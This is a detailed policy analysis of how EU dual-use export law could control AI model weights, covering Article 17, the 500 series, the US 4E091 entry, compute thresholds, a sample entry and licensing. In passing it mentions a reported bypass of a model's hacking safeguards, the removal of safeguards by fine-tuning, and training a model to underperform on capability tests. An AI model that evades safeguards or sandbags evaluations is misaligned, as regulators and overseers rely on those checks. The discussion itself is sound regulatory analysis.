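Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot amend it. Unless the Commission put an AI entry in a separate act, either institution could stop the entry only by blocking the whole annual update, including any nuclear and chemical items.

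The Commission usually updates Annex I at least once a year, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The 2024 update, a typical example, aligned the list with decisions that four international groups had taken in 2023, according to the European Commission's *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024). The Commission adopted the update on 5 September 2024, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 7 November. On the same timetable, if a state proposed an AI entry in early 2027, the entry could take effect in November 2028 at the earliest. By then, the Paris company could have completed six consecutive 104-day training runs.

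The EU has little say in the early steps because the members of Wassenaar are individual states. The European Commission complained in its *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) that Member States did not coordinate their positions before regime meetings. Cyprus was not a member of Wassenaar at the time, so it had to apply entries that it had no part in adopting.

### The limit in Article 17

Article 17 lets the Commission amend Annex I only "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that the Member States or the EU have accepted "as members" of an international export control regime or similar arrangement, or by ratifying a treaty. The Commission therefore could not list model weights above some size solely because it considered them dangerous.

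The European Commission confirmed this reading in its White Paper, where it wrote that the EU lacked the legal provisions to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, "except in very limited areas". Its main example was cyber-surveillance under Article 5, which needs coordinated action by all Member States and was still untested. The general Paris model is not a cyber-surveillance item, so this exception would not cover it.

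The Commission also holds its power under Article 17 for only five years at a time. The first term ended on 9 September 2026. The Commission argued for a tacit extension of another five years in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), published that July. Such an extension takes effect unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

### How the route stalled after 2022

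Any Wassenaar member, including Russia, can veto a new entry. Agreement became much harder to reach after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The White Paper describes Russia as "reported" to have blocked important controls on emerging technologies, citing testimony to the US Senate because the regimes negotiate in private. A year and a half later, the European Commission wrote more directly, in the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), that the regimes had made few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour.

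The route is narrower than before but still open. According to The Brussels Times, the November 2026 update still included decisions made in 2025 by Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Russia might also accept some controls on AI, for example if it wanted to keep a capability away from non-state groups.

For some specialised models, the Australia Group could be a better place to start. It deals with chemical and biological items, and the EU is a member while Russia is not. A state could propose an entry there for models trained to design dangerous pathogens. If the group adopted it, the Commission could then copy it into Annex I in the ordinary way. But the Australia Group also needs consensus, and general-purpose models fall well outside its usual work.

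### The White Paper and the Council's reply

In January 2024 the Commission proposed adding to Annex I the items that EU Member States supported but that certain regime members, particularly Russia, had blocked. It saw two ways to do this. Parliament and the Council could pass a law amending Annex I, or the Commission could adopt a delegated act under Article 17. The Commission would consider a delegated act only if Member States could confirm that they had made the necessary international commitments.

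The Commission also asked whether the EU needed a new legal power to introduce common controls faster. Such a power could let the EU list AI model weights without waiting for any regime, but the Commission did not propose a text.

Member States were willing to bypass the Russian veto but not to give up much control. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), adopted in May, they invited the Commission to analyse whether Article 17 could be used to add such items "temporarily", as they considered the ordinary legislative procedure unsuitable for this. They also stressed that national controls remain a Member State competence, and did not take up the proposed power to act without the regimes.

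The Commission had also proposed a senior political forum on export controls. The Council replied that it already had a working party for such discussions, and that this group could hold high-level meetings when necessary. An AI entry would therefore still depend mainly on national governments wanting one.

### How the Commission created the 500 series

The Commission used Article 17 for blocked items for the first time in 2025. The Member States opened the way with a notice that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The process then moved quickly:

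| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 May | Member States notify the Commission of their commitments |
| 5 June | The Commission sends documents to Parliament and the Council |
| 12 June | The Commission consults the Dual-Use Coordination Group |
| 8 September | The Commission adopts the delegated act |
| 8 November | Parliament's deadline for objections passes |
| 14 November | The act appears in the Official Journal as Regulation 2025/2003 |
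| 15 November | The new entries take effect |

The process took less than six months from the notice. Hogan Lovells reports that Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič described the change as a significant shift away from relying on international consensus. According to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service reported that many experts saw the move as a sign that the EU was consolidating its powers over export control.

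The Commission repeated the method in 2026 with Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, which combined regime decisions with further commitments that Member States had accepted within Wassenaar. It also expanded existing 500-series entries such as 3A501 and 3B501. After two successive updates, the series looks more like a regular part of the system than an emergency measure.

The Council had asked only about adding items temporarily, but the 2025 act has no expiry date. The new entries may still be temporary in the sense that the Commission could replace their 500-series codes with ordinary ones if Wassenaar later adopted the same controls.

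### Whether the 500 series stretches Article 17

The case for the Commission rests on the wording of Article 17, which refers to commitments that states have accepted "as members" of a regime and does not expressly require the regime itself to have adopted them. A state can negotiate and support an entry in Wassenaar, then promise to apply it even though Russia has voted no. In the 2025 memorandum, the Commission openly relied on commitments that were not yet on the regime's list.

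On the other hand, Wassenaar decides by consensus, so a failed proposal creates no commitment there. The Member States can promise each other to apply it anyway, but it is then unclear what their Wassenaar membership adds. The Council's conclusions note that the Commission had until then used Article 17 to incorporate controls "agreed in" the regimes or required by treaties. The 2025 memorandum does not explain to whom the states made their new commitments.

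If Cyprus was still outside Wassenaar in May 2025, it could not have accepted the commitments as a member. The word "also" in the notice may account for this, since it suggests that the states accepted them in some other capacity too.

The Commission's reading is defensible for the chips and quantum computers it has listed so far, assuming those entries came from detailed drafts that most Wassenaar members supported. All Member States agreed to the controls, and neither Parliament nor the Council stopped them. A company that needed a licence for a 500-series item could still challenge the entry's legality in a national court, but only the Court of Justice could declare it invalid.

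### Whether the 500 series could carry an entry for weights

If all 27 Member States wrote to the Commission that, as members of Wassenaar, they had committed to controlling closed weights above a certain size, but none had ever raised the matter in Wassenaar, the letter would be circular. The states would have made the commitment only so that the Commission could act on it. Article 17 would then become the independent power that the Commission had said the EU lacked.

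Starting with a real proposal in Wassenaar would be safer. If most members supported it and one or two blocked it, the Member States could accept the control together with partners such as Japan and Canada. The Commission would then have a text that many governments had examined and evidence of a commitment to countries outside the EU. The United States wrote its own entry for weights in January 2025, but no Member State has accepted it as a commitment.

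Unanimity would probably remain necessary. In 2025 the Commission relied on a notice from all the Member States, so under that practice each of the 27 has a veto, though Russia no longer does. If France refused to support an entry that covered the Paris company's model, the other 26 could argue that Article 17 does not require every Member State's acceptance, since Cyprus already has to apply Wassenaar entries it never voted on. But those entries rest on a Wassenaar decision, whereas an entry for weights would rest only on the Member States' commitments.

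If the states did agree, the Commission could use Article 17 to add an entry for weights to Annex I. Annex I also contains the definitions of "software" and "technology", so the Commission could specify in the same act that weights count as one or the other, provided the commitment covered this. It could not change the definition of "export", which is in Article 2. The Commission could therefore write an exclusion for a foreign customer's queries into the entry, but extending the definition to count them as an export of the model would require a new law.

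### Changing the law or starting with national lists

If the Commission proposes an amendment to the Regulation, Parliament and the Council can adopt it without a commitment from any regime. The EU has this power because the Court of Justice held in two 1995 cases, *Werner* and *Leifer*, that restrictions on dual-use exports belong to the common commercial policy even when their purpose is security.

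A new law would also remove the national veto, because the Council can pass it by qualified majority, which requires 15 of the 27 member states representing 65% of the EU's population. However, legislation can take years. The Commission proposed the current Regulation in September 2016, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in May 2021. A short law adding a single entry should take much less time than a complete rewrite, but both institutions could amend it, and a debate on AI would attract many amendments.

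| Route | Who has to agree | Time taken so far | Main difficulty for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime decision, then delegated act | Every member of the regime | About 11 months from decision to law | One state can block it |
| 500 series | All 27 Member States, in practice | Under six months from their notice | Needs a credible international commitment |
| Amending law | Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council | Almost five years for the 2021 Regulation | Slow, and open to amendment |
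| National list | One government | No fixed period | Binds exporters in one state only |

National lists can also help prepare an EU entry. Spain, the Netherlands and Finland listed chipmaking tools, quantum computers or advanced chips before the Commission added such items to Annex I. By then, governments had working definitions and companies had some experience of applying them. Hogan Lovells expected states to repeal or amend national controls that overlapped with the new entries, and the Netherlands did so within ten days. No state has listed weights, so nobody has tested a definition of them through national controls.

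The Commission considers this route unreliable. In its White Paper, it pointed out that a state that adopts a list cannot know whether others have taken it up. Most states were applying, or planned to apply, each other's lists through private notices to individual exporters, and these can miss companies the authority does not know about. If another country challenged a national control at the World Trade Organization, the Commission would have to defend it on behalf of the whole EU, despite having had no say in adopting it.

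An authority would have to find a developer before it could send such a notice. That is easy with the maker of a large machine but harder with a small company that has fine-tuned someone else's model. An Annex I entry avoids the problem because it applies to every exporter at once, without individual notices.

### The 2026 evaluation

The Regulation requires the Commission to evaluate it between 2026 and 2028. The Commission proposed in its White Paper to bring this forward to early 2025, but the Council gave priority to implementing the existing rules, some of which member states had not yet used. The public consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026.

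According to the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, the evaluation covers the whole Regulation, including its controls on cyber-surveillance. The Commission invited comments from anyone interested and ran separate surveys for businesses and for researchers. It listed the Regulation's aims, such as preventing dangerous exports, protecting human rights, and supporting legitimate trade while reducing paperwork, and noted that lawmakers had intended the 2021 text to address technological advances.

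AI models are a hard test of that intention. Developers and authorities can use the evaluation to raise problems that a new list entry could not solve, such as whether encrypted storage abroad should count as an export, or why the rules on technical assistance for an unlisted model differ between states. The Commission must report its main findings to Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee. The report will not itself change the law, but it could lead to a proposal for a new power to list items.

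The Commission has suggested that changes may be necessary to deal with emerging security threats while reducing burdens on business, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). These aims conflict for model weights, because an AI entry would impose a licence requirement on companies that have never needed a licence. The Commission would have to show that the security benefit justified this.

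### Russia's veto and the missing proposal

The White Paper, the Council's conclusions and the 2025 memorandum do not discuss AI models or explain why Annex I has no AI entry. Possible explanations therefore have to come from what governments have done in related cases.

Russia's veto poorly explains why Annex I has no entry for model weights, although it is the best-documented obstacle to new controls in general. The Commission created the 500 series for items that Russia had blocked and all Member States supported. If weights had been among those items, the Commission could have added them in 2025 or 2026. It did not, so either nobody had drafted a suitable entry or at least one Member State did not want it.

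There is no public evidence that any Wassenaar member has proposed an entry for general model weights, though one may have done so, since members negotiate in confidence. Even so, probably no proposal has got far enough for a Russian veto to matter.

### The lack of an agreed threshold

Exporters have to be able to tell from a list entry where control begins. For chips, officials can use established measures of speed and data transfer. For weights, they would have to choose a measure such as the number of parameters, the training compute or the results of dangerous-capability tests, and each of these can overstate or understate a model's risk.

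Similar trouble delayed controls on 3D printers and quantum computers. It is plausible that it has also held back an AI entry, but this is an inference. It cannot be the whole explanation, because governments will accept an imperfect threshold if they want a control badly enough. The EU eventually listed quantum computers, and the United States wrote a threshold for model weights.

### A preference for controlling chips

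Both recent updates to Annex I added chips or the tools for making them, and neither added an AI model. One possible reason is that officials think hardware is the better place to intervene. Customs officers can inspect a crate of chips, and a buyer who wants more needs another shipment, whereas a buyer of weights can copy the file.

But the updates may reflect which drafts were ready. Wassenaar members had been discussing chip and quantum controls for years, so the Commission had texts it could use. Allied governments were also pushing for chip controls. The Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's advanced chipmaking machines under US pressure. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry organisation, expects EU-level controls to help states resist such pressure together. There is no record of an ally pressing a Member State to control European weights.

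Controlling chips first would also leave open the option of controlling weights later. Chip controls do nothing about a buyer that already has enough chips and lacks only a good model. If officials thought such buyers were a serious risk, they would have a reason to add weights to the list as well.

### Europe as a user of foreign models

The strongest models come from American developers, and the best open-weight models come from China. An EU export control would therefore cover few of the models that governments worry about most. Some European leaders also doubt that the EU should try to catch up. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German news site heise, reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen leans towards using AI rather than building frontier models. Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier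 lab unrealistic.

Europe's weaker position is well documented, but its effect on Annex I is an inference. An item can be controlled even if few companies export it, as the Dutch controls on ASML show, but European models are rarely as hard to replace as ASML's machines. If the EU refused a licence for the Paris company's weights, the buyer might download a Chinese model of similar quality the same day.

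Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral AI, draws a different conclusion from Europe's dependence. On 2 November 2026 he called for Europe to go its own way, warning that European companies could lose access to the best American and Chinese models if governments came to treat AI as a weapon of war (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI als Kriegswaffe?*, 2026). In an October essay he had argued that giving up on frontier models would be a basic mistake, and *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports his warning that Europe would be left with "leftovers".

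Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument, because Mistral sells the European alternative. But the risk is real, since the United States placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Mensch's warning is about foreign controls that would hurt European users, not an EU control on European exports. In response, governments might avoid an AI entry to help European developers grow, or they might adopt one to persuade the United States that powerful models would be safe in Europe, much as Finland gained easier access to some American technology after it adopted its own list.

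### Fear of harming European developers and open weights

An entry for weights would heavily burden companies that deliver models to customers instead of only running them online. Mistral promotes open-weight models that customers can install on their own servers and adapt with their own data, according to 凤凰网科技's *美管制Anthropic正中对手下怀 “欧洲版OpenAI”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider reporting. The same article puts Mistral's value at about $13.6 billion, compared with $965 billion for Anthropic. A smaller company has fewer staff to handle licence applications, and a foreign customer in a hurry may choose a supplier that does not need a licence.

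The public-domain exemption would only partly protect open weights, because it does not cover their first release. If an official took three months to decide on a licence, the model could be out of date before anyone was allowed to download it. That delay could matter more than the paperwork to a company whose reputation depends on regular open releases.

Governments care about these costs in general. In its reply to the White Paper, the Council of the European Union stressed a level playing field, openness and good conditions for research. No published document shows that a Member State rejected an AI entry because of these costs, so the link remains an inference. It is especially plausible for France, which has a leading model developer to protect and, under 2025 practice, can keep weights out of the 500 series by withholding its agreement.

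## Drafting an entry for model weights

Whichever route lawmakers choose, the entry must identify the controlled object, set the point where control begins, list the exclusions and deal with models that developers build from other models. The United States addressed all four in entry 4E091 in January 2025. No exporter ever had to comply with it, but it gives EU drafters a complete text to borrow from.

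### The US entry of January 2025

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, added an entry to the US control list headed "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'". Notes under the heading exclude published weights, most models derived from them, and some closed models that are no better than published ones.

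A company would have needed a licence, or a licence exception, to send such weights to any country. The Bureau would have presumed approval for exports to 18 partner destinations and refusal for all others. Only ten EU Member States were among the 18, so a company based in Poland would have faced a presumption of refusal, while a German competitor could have received the weights under a licence exception.

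The entry also covered weights made outside the United States if the developer trained them on advanced chips or servers that were subject to US export rules. Fine-tuning or compressing the weights on other equipment did not remove the control. If the Paris company had used such chips to train a closed model with 10²⁶ operations, it could have needed a US licence to send the weights from France to Brazil. An EU drafter cannot copy this part, because Annex I only lists the items and under Article 2 an export has to leave the EU.

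The Bureau announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, that it was rescinding the whole rule and would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports that the Bureau planned a replacement but did not specifically address the control on weights. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, marks the rule as defunct. Removing text from US regulations takes a published amendment, not just an announcement, so a company subject to US law should still check the current control list.

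### Naming the object

The US heading names parameters directly, which avoids the dispute over whether weights are software or technology. An EU entry should do the same, but the drafter still has to put it in group D (software) or group E (technology), and that choice can affect whether training know-how is controlled too. Entry 4E001 covers technology for developing listed software in Category 4, so if the Commission put weights in group D, training know-how "required" for them could come under control unintentionally. If it put them in group E, as the United States did, 4E001 would not cover the know-how, because it does not control technology for producing other technology.

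There is a good argument for leaving know-how out of the entry, at least at first. The same training code and data recipe can produce a model just below or just above the threshold, so an exporter could rarely tell whether the code and recipe were controlled. However, leaving them out would still let a recipient with enough chips learn how to train a controlled model.

The drafter also has to decide how much of a model's weights a file must contain to count as a controlled item. The US heading covers any learned value, so a company could not avoid it by sending the Paris model's 800 gigabytes in two halves. But it also covers, if read literally, a single layer that an engineer sends to a colleague abroad for debugging. A better wording would cover any set of weights sufficient to run the model, whether they arrive in one transfer or several. This wording would leave out small adapters, which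 the drafter could add by name.

### Counting the training operations

The rule of thumb behind the Paris company's figures also appears in the notes to 4E091. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for the Paris model.

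Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Paris model took 3.6 times that many operations, which is about a third of the US threshold of 10²⁶. The company trained it for 104 days on 10,000 chips and would need about 289 days on the same chips to reach the US threshold.

The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token. Many developers now build "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the Paris model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training it would take a tenth of the operations, and the same 800-gigabyte file would fall below both thresholds.

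| Version of the Paris model | Operations under the US counting rules | Reaches 10²⁵? | Reaches 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Same size, but a tenth of the parameters active per token | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Copy fine-tuned for breaking into computers | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| General model compressed to 200 gigabytes | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Next model, with 12% of its text written by a large closed model | 1.18 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

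### What a compute threshold misses

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can apply it themselves. They plan how much computing power to use before training starts, so they know early whether they will need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance because models with the same architecture generally perform better when trained with more compute. The Bureau also said it would consider better measures if any became available.

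Architectures and training methods change, however. Suppose that each year better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability. A developer that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ by January 2027, which is less than the Paris model used. An entry with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would miss models as capable as those it was written to control. Lowering the threshold every year would help, but each change would need a new delegated act.

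Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another, causes a different problem. The new model can pick up much of the older one's ability with far less training. The US notes deal with this by adding the older model's training to the count if all of these conditions are met:

- The older model produced the data for more than 10% of the new model's training operations.
- The data is unpublished.
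- The older model's weights are also unpublished.

Suppose a closed model of 600 billion parameters generated 12% of the text for the Paris company's next model, and that training the closed model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The company would have to add that figure, plus about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for generating the text. Its total would rise from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to about 1.18 × 10²⁶. If the share were 9%, the company would add nothing. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a company that buys text from a competitor's model may not know how many operations that model's training took.

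Compression is less of a problem. Storing each of the Paris model's parameters in half a byte instead of two would shrink the file to 200 gigabytes, but it wouldn't change the model's training history. A threshold based on file size would be much easier to get around.

The count also leaves out computing power that a recipient uses after delivery. Many models now do better on hard problems if they first write out a long chain of reasoning. A recipient that lets the Paris model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning per question, instead of 1,000, uses about a hundred times as much computing power on each answer. The same weights may then produce results that nobody saw in tests before the export.

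Finally, compute is a poor measure of the risk from specialised models. Training a biology model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the AI Act's threshold. If officials are mainly worried about pathogens, they might care more about that model than about the one in Paris.

### Excluding published weights

The Bureau excluded published weights because it judged that, for now, their benefits outweighed their risks. It mentioned small companies that build translation tools on open models, and independent researchers who study safety. It also knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Elsewhere, the rule's text as reproduced by AGORA exempts "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

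Annex I already exempts weights in the public domain, but by default the first upload of a listed item needs a licence. To follow the US approach, the drafter of an EU entry would have to state that publishing weights does not require a licence.

*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the exemption a widely noted loophole and compares it to restricting access to a factory while posting the blueprints online. But it also concedes that nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control at that point, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The last chokepoint for a weights file is its first upload.

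Requiring a licence for that upload would restrict what a developer may publish. In the United States, this raises the question of whether weights are speech protected by the First Amendment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers it likely that the amendment protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, regards the question as unsettled but proposes that any licensing regime for weights include free-speech protections. Such protections make sense for the EU too, because its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both freedom of expression and scientific research. The simplest protection would be to limit the entry to closed weights and leave publication unrestricted, despite the loophole.

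### Excluding closed models that are no better than open ones

The Bureau also wanted to exempt closed models less capable than the best published one, since nobody has a reason to steal a model if a better one is free to download. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, even sceptics rated it roughly on par with rivals. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the same month that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, the exemption would end controls on a frontier closed model within about half a year of its release. The Paris model may already be no better than an open one.

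The US wording does not quite achieve this aim, because it turns the capability threshold back into a compute threshold. A closed model needs no licence if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. Suppose that number is 1.5 × 10²⁶. A closed model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations then needs no licence, even if its developer used better, unpublished methods and it outperforms the published model. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ stays controlled, even if poor methods made it worse than the first closed model. To give exporters certainty, the notes add that the limit should not fall as training methods improve, but this solves neither problem. An EU drafter should compare the models' abilities directly.

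### Derived models

If a developer fine-tunes a closed model, the US entry counts the original training as well as the new training. A fine-tuned copy of a controlled model therefore stays controlled. Models derived from published weights get more generous treatment. They stay free unless the additional training exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training total, whichever is higher. (The Bureau's explanation gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry itself has 2.5.)

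The EU would need a similar rule. Without one, a software firm in Lyon that spent an evening tuning a large open model on tax law might need a licence to send the result to an accountant in Geneva, because the new file would be unpublished and would incorporate all of the original training.

But the US limit of 25% on extra training is far too high to catch dangerous fine-tuning. If the 25% refers to the original training, a developer could add up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations to a published model that took 2 × 10²⁶, which is more than the Paris model's entire training. Fine-tuning the Paris model to break into computers took 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, about one ten-thousandth of that allowance. The purpose of the extra training would be a better test than the amount.

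### Capability tests

A capability test measures what officials are worried about. It can cover a small biology model and leave out a large model that is good only at drafting contracts. It also does not need updating when training becomes more efficient.

Under US guidelines from August 2026, makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities are to submit them voluntarily for government testing before release, while open US models are exempt. Developers and officials could disagree about which models count as state of the art (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The administration had still not published the framework in October, which left its coverage unclear (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

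Vague coverage is a bigger problem in an export control than in a voluntary scheme, because a mistake can be an offence. Test results also depend on the tester's method. With a simple prompt, the Paris model might solve 45 of 100 tasks in one laboratory. Another laboratory might give it better tools and more time, and get 58. If control begins at 50, the two laboratories would classify the same file differently. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the test, and a buyer could later restore the ability with a little fine-tuning.

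Narrow entries, like the one SIPRI suggests for facial recognition, would be much easier to test, because an official can measure how often a system identifies the right face. But they would not cover a general model that can do many sensitive tasks fairly well. SIPRI also recommends that states say more clearly which end uses should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons.

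### Lists of named models

The most certain entry would name the models it controls. Exporters would not need to calculate or test anything, and officials could choose exactly the models that worried them.

A list of named models would go out of date quickly. Even the fast procedure for the 500 series took almost six months, long enough for the Paris company to train a successor. The company could also fine-tune a listed model and rename it, so the entry would need a rule on derived models anyway. A list that named one company's product but not a competitor's equally capable one would invite a legal challenge. For these reasons, naming models suits a temporary order better than a permanent list.

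### Controlling access: the order of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States used an order of this kind to restrict people's access to two models rather than the export of a file. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter, received on 12 June, requiring the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

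Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Its exact legal basis is less clear. Anthropic refers only to "national security authorities", and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes an export control directive without naming a statute. The law firm calls the directive the first known US use of export control powers against a particular frontier model.

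Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It replied that the technique had uncovered only minor flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The restriction did not last long. On 7 July, dpa-AFX's *Nach US-Blockade* (2026) described the blocks as temporary and reported that the EU was to respond better to such measures in future. By August, a Wall Street Journal headline said the Fable ban was over.

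The European Commission responded on 14 June. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but objected to the difference in treatment, saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission also saw the episode as another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. It would struggle to defend an EU entry that cut off Canada or Japan in the same way.

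The best argument for controlling access is that a customer can do harm with a model without having the weights. Access is also reversible, since a developer can close an account but cannot recall a file, and controlling it allows finer distinctions. According to Greenberg Traurig, Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. An online service can offer the two versions to different customers, but an entry for weights should treat them alike, because someone with the file can remove safeguards more easily.

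The main weakness is that the developer has to know who is using its model. Greenberg Traurig points out that requests can arrive through other companies' software and automated agents, which makes nationality very hard to check. Anthropic shut out everyone, including Americans, which shows how much lawful use such a control can stop. The 2025 rule, by design, did not restrict online access. The EU could base a control on users' location instead of their nationality, which would be easier to check, but extending the Regulation to all foreign queries would probably require amending Article 2.

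### A sample entry

A workable compromise would use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test result to decide which need a licence. The AI Act's threshold is a convenient starting point because EU developers already have to check whether they exceed it. The entry below illustrates this approach in the style of Annex I. No institution has proposed it, and the test and scores are invented.

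> **4D5xx** 'Model weights' of an artificial intelligence model having all of the following:
>
> a. 'Training operations' of 10²⁵ or more; **and**
>
> b. A result of at least 50 out of 100 in the 'reference test', with all safeguards disabled.
>
> *Note 1:* 4D5xx does not control 'model weights' of a model whose result is no more than 5 points above that of the best model "in the public domain".
>
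> *Note 2:* 4D5xx does not control 'model weights' derived from a model "in the public domain" by further training unrelated to computer security.
>
> *Note 3:* 4D5xx does not apply to remote use of a model that does not allow the user to obtain 'model weights'.
>
> *Note 4:* 4E001 does not apply to "technology" for items specified in 4D5xx.
>
> *Technical Notes:*
>
> *1. 'Model weights' are values learned in training, in any format, sufficient to run the model and sent in one or more transfers. For the purposes of this Regulation, they are "software".*
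>
> *2. 'Training operations' include pre-training, all later training, and the training of any unpublished model that generated more than 10% of the training data.*
>
> *3. The 'reference test' is a set of 100 tasks in breaking into computers, which the competent authorities administer under identical conditions.*

Suppose the Paris company's current general model solves 35 of the 100 tasks, its fine-tuned copy and next general model each solve 60, and the best public model solves 48. The two models that solve 60 would need a licence because they are above both 50 and 53, but the current general model would not. The new entry would close a gap in 4D004, which covers the fine-tuned copy but not a general model that is just as good at breaking into computers. If someone then published a model that solved 57 tasks, the new entry would no longer cover either model that solves 60, though the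 fine-tuned copy would probably still fall under 4D004.

Developers would object that they could not classify their own products. Publishing the test tasks would let models learn the answers, but keeping them secret would mean that every developer above 10²⁵ would have to hand over its model, or let officials test it on the developer's own machines, before it knew whether it needed a licence. Exporters normally classify items themselves, so official testing would be a significant departure from how Annex I works. It is probably acceptable for the few companies that train models this large, but not for the many firms that adapt them, so Note 2 exempts most of those firms from testing.

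Security officials would complain that the entry is too narrow because it does not cover small models, biological weapons or online access. More tests could cover more dangers, but each would need its own tasks and score, and the Member States would have to agree on them. For small models trained for one dangerous purpose, it would be simpler to write narrow entries of the kind SIPRI suggests.

Developers of open models would object to needing a licence for the first upload. The sample entry keeps this requirement because it leaves the EU's usual rule unchanged. A fifth note could remove the requirement, but an authority could then not stop the release of a model far better at breaking into computers than existing open ones.

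The most serious objection is that the entry would delay foreign buyers only briefly. The UK institute estimates that a buyer who cannot get a leading closed model could download a model with similar cyber capabilities four to seven months later. That delay is useful if software makers use the closed model in the meantime to find and fix flaws. Otherwise, the EU would have put its developers through testing and licensing for very little benefit.

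## Licensing and enforcing a control on weights

If the EU added the Paris company's weights to Annex I, the company would need a licence for every export of them. If the SBDU invoked Article 4 instead, the company would need one for the suspect sale. Either way, it would deal with much the same officials and forms as a machine-tool maker. The main differences are that general licences could allow many transfers without a decision on each one, and that customs officers would not see the file leave.

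### Applying for a licence

According to *Software in der Exportkontrolle* (Belkaceme, 2023), a guide from the Stuttgart chamber of commerce, an exporter must check two things before applying for a licence, namely whether sanctions restrict such exports to the destination country and whether the customer is on a sanctions list. Sanctions take precedence over the ordinary licensing rules.

The company then applies to the SBDU, France's dual-use licensing office. Some member states divide licensing between several authorities. According to the May 2026 note in the Official Journal of the European Union, Belgium has three regional offices, and Sweden's radiation safety authority licenses nuclear items. A Swedish developer of a centrifuge-design model would therefore apply to the radiation safety authority.

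The company supplies its end-use information with the application. The European Union sets no common deadline for a decision, so waiting times depend on national law and practice.

The standard licence form also has fields for the quantity and for deducting each shipment from the total. This works for 40 machine tools but not for a file that the buyer can copy. For weights, the SBDU would do better to specify where the buyer may store them, on how many servers, and who may open them.

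The company also has to classify the file as it is on the day of export because, according to Belkaceme, the software's condition at that moment determines its classification. Suppose an entry covered weights trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the company sent a backup to Norway every six hours during its 104-day training run. The model would cross the threshold on day 29, so the first 115 backups would need no licence, but the remaining 301 would.

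According to BAFA's leaflet *Immaterieller Technologietransfer (ITT)*, an item may count as unlisted if its listed features are locked and do not work at the time of export. The lock must be effective by current technical standards, and it must be possible to record when someone unlocks the item. A model's safeguards would rarely qualify as such a lock, because a recipient with the weights can remove the safeguards with a little fine-tuning.

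### Choosing a type of licence

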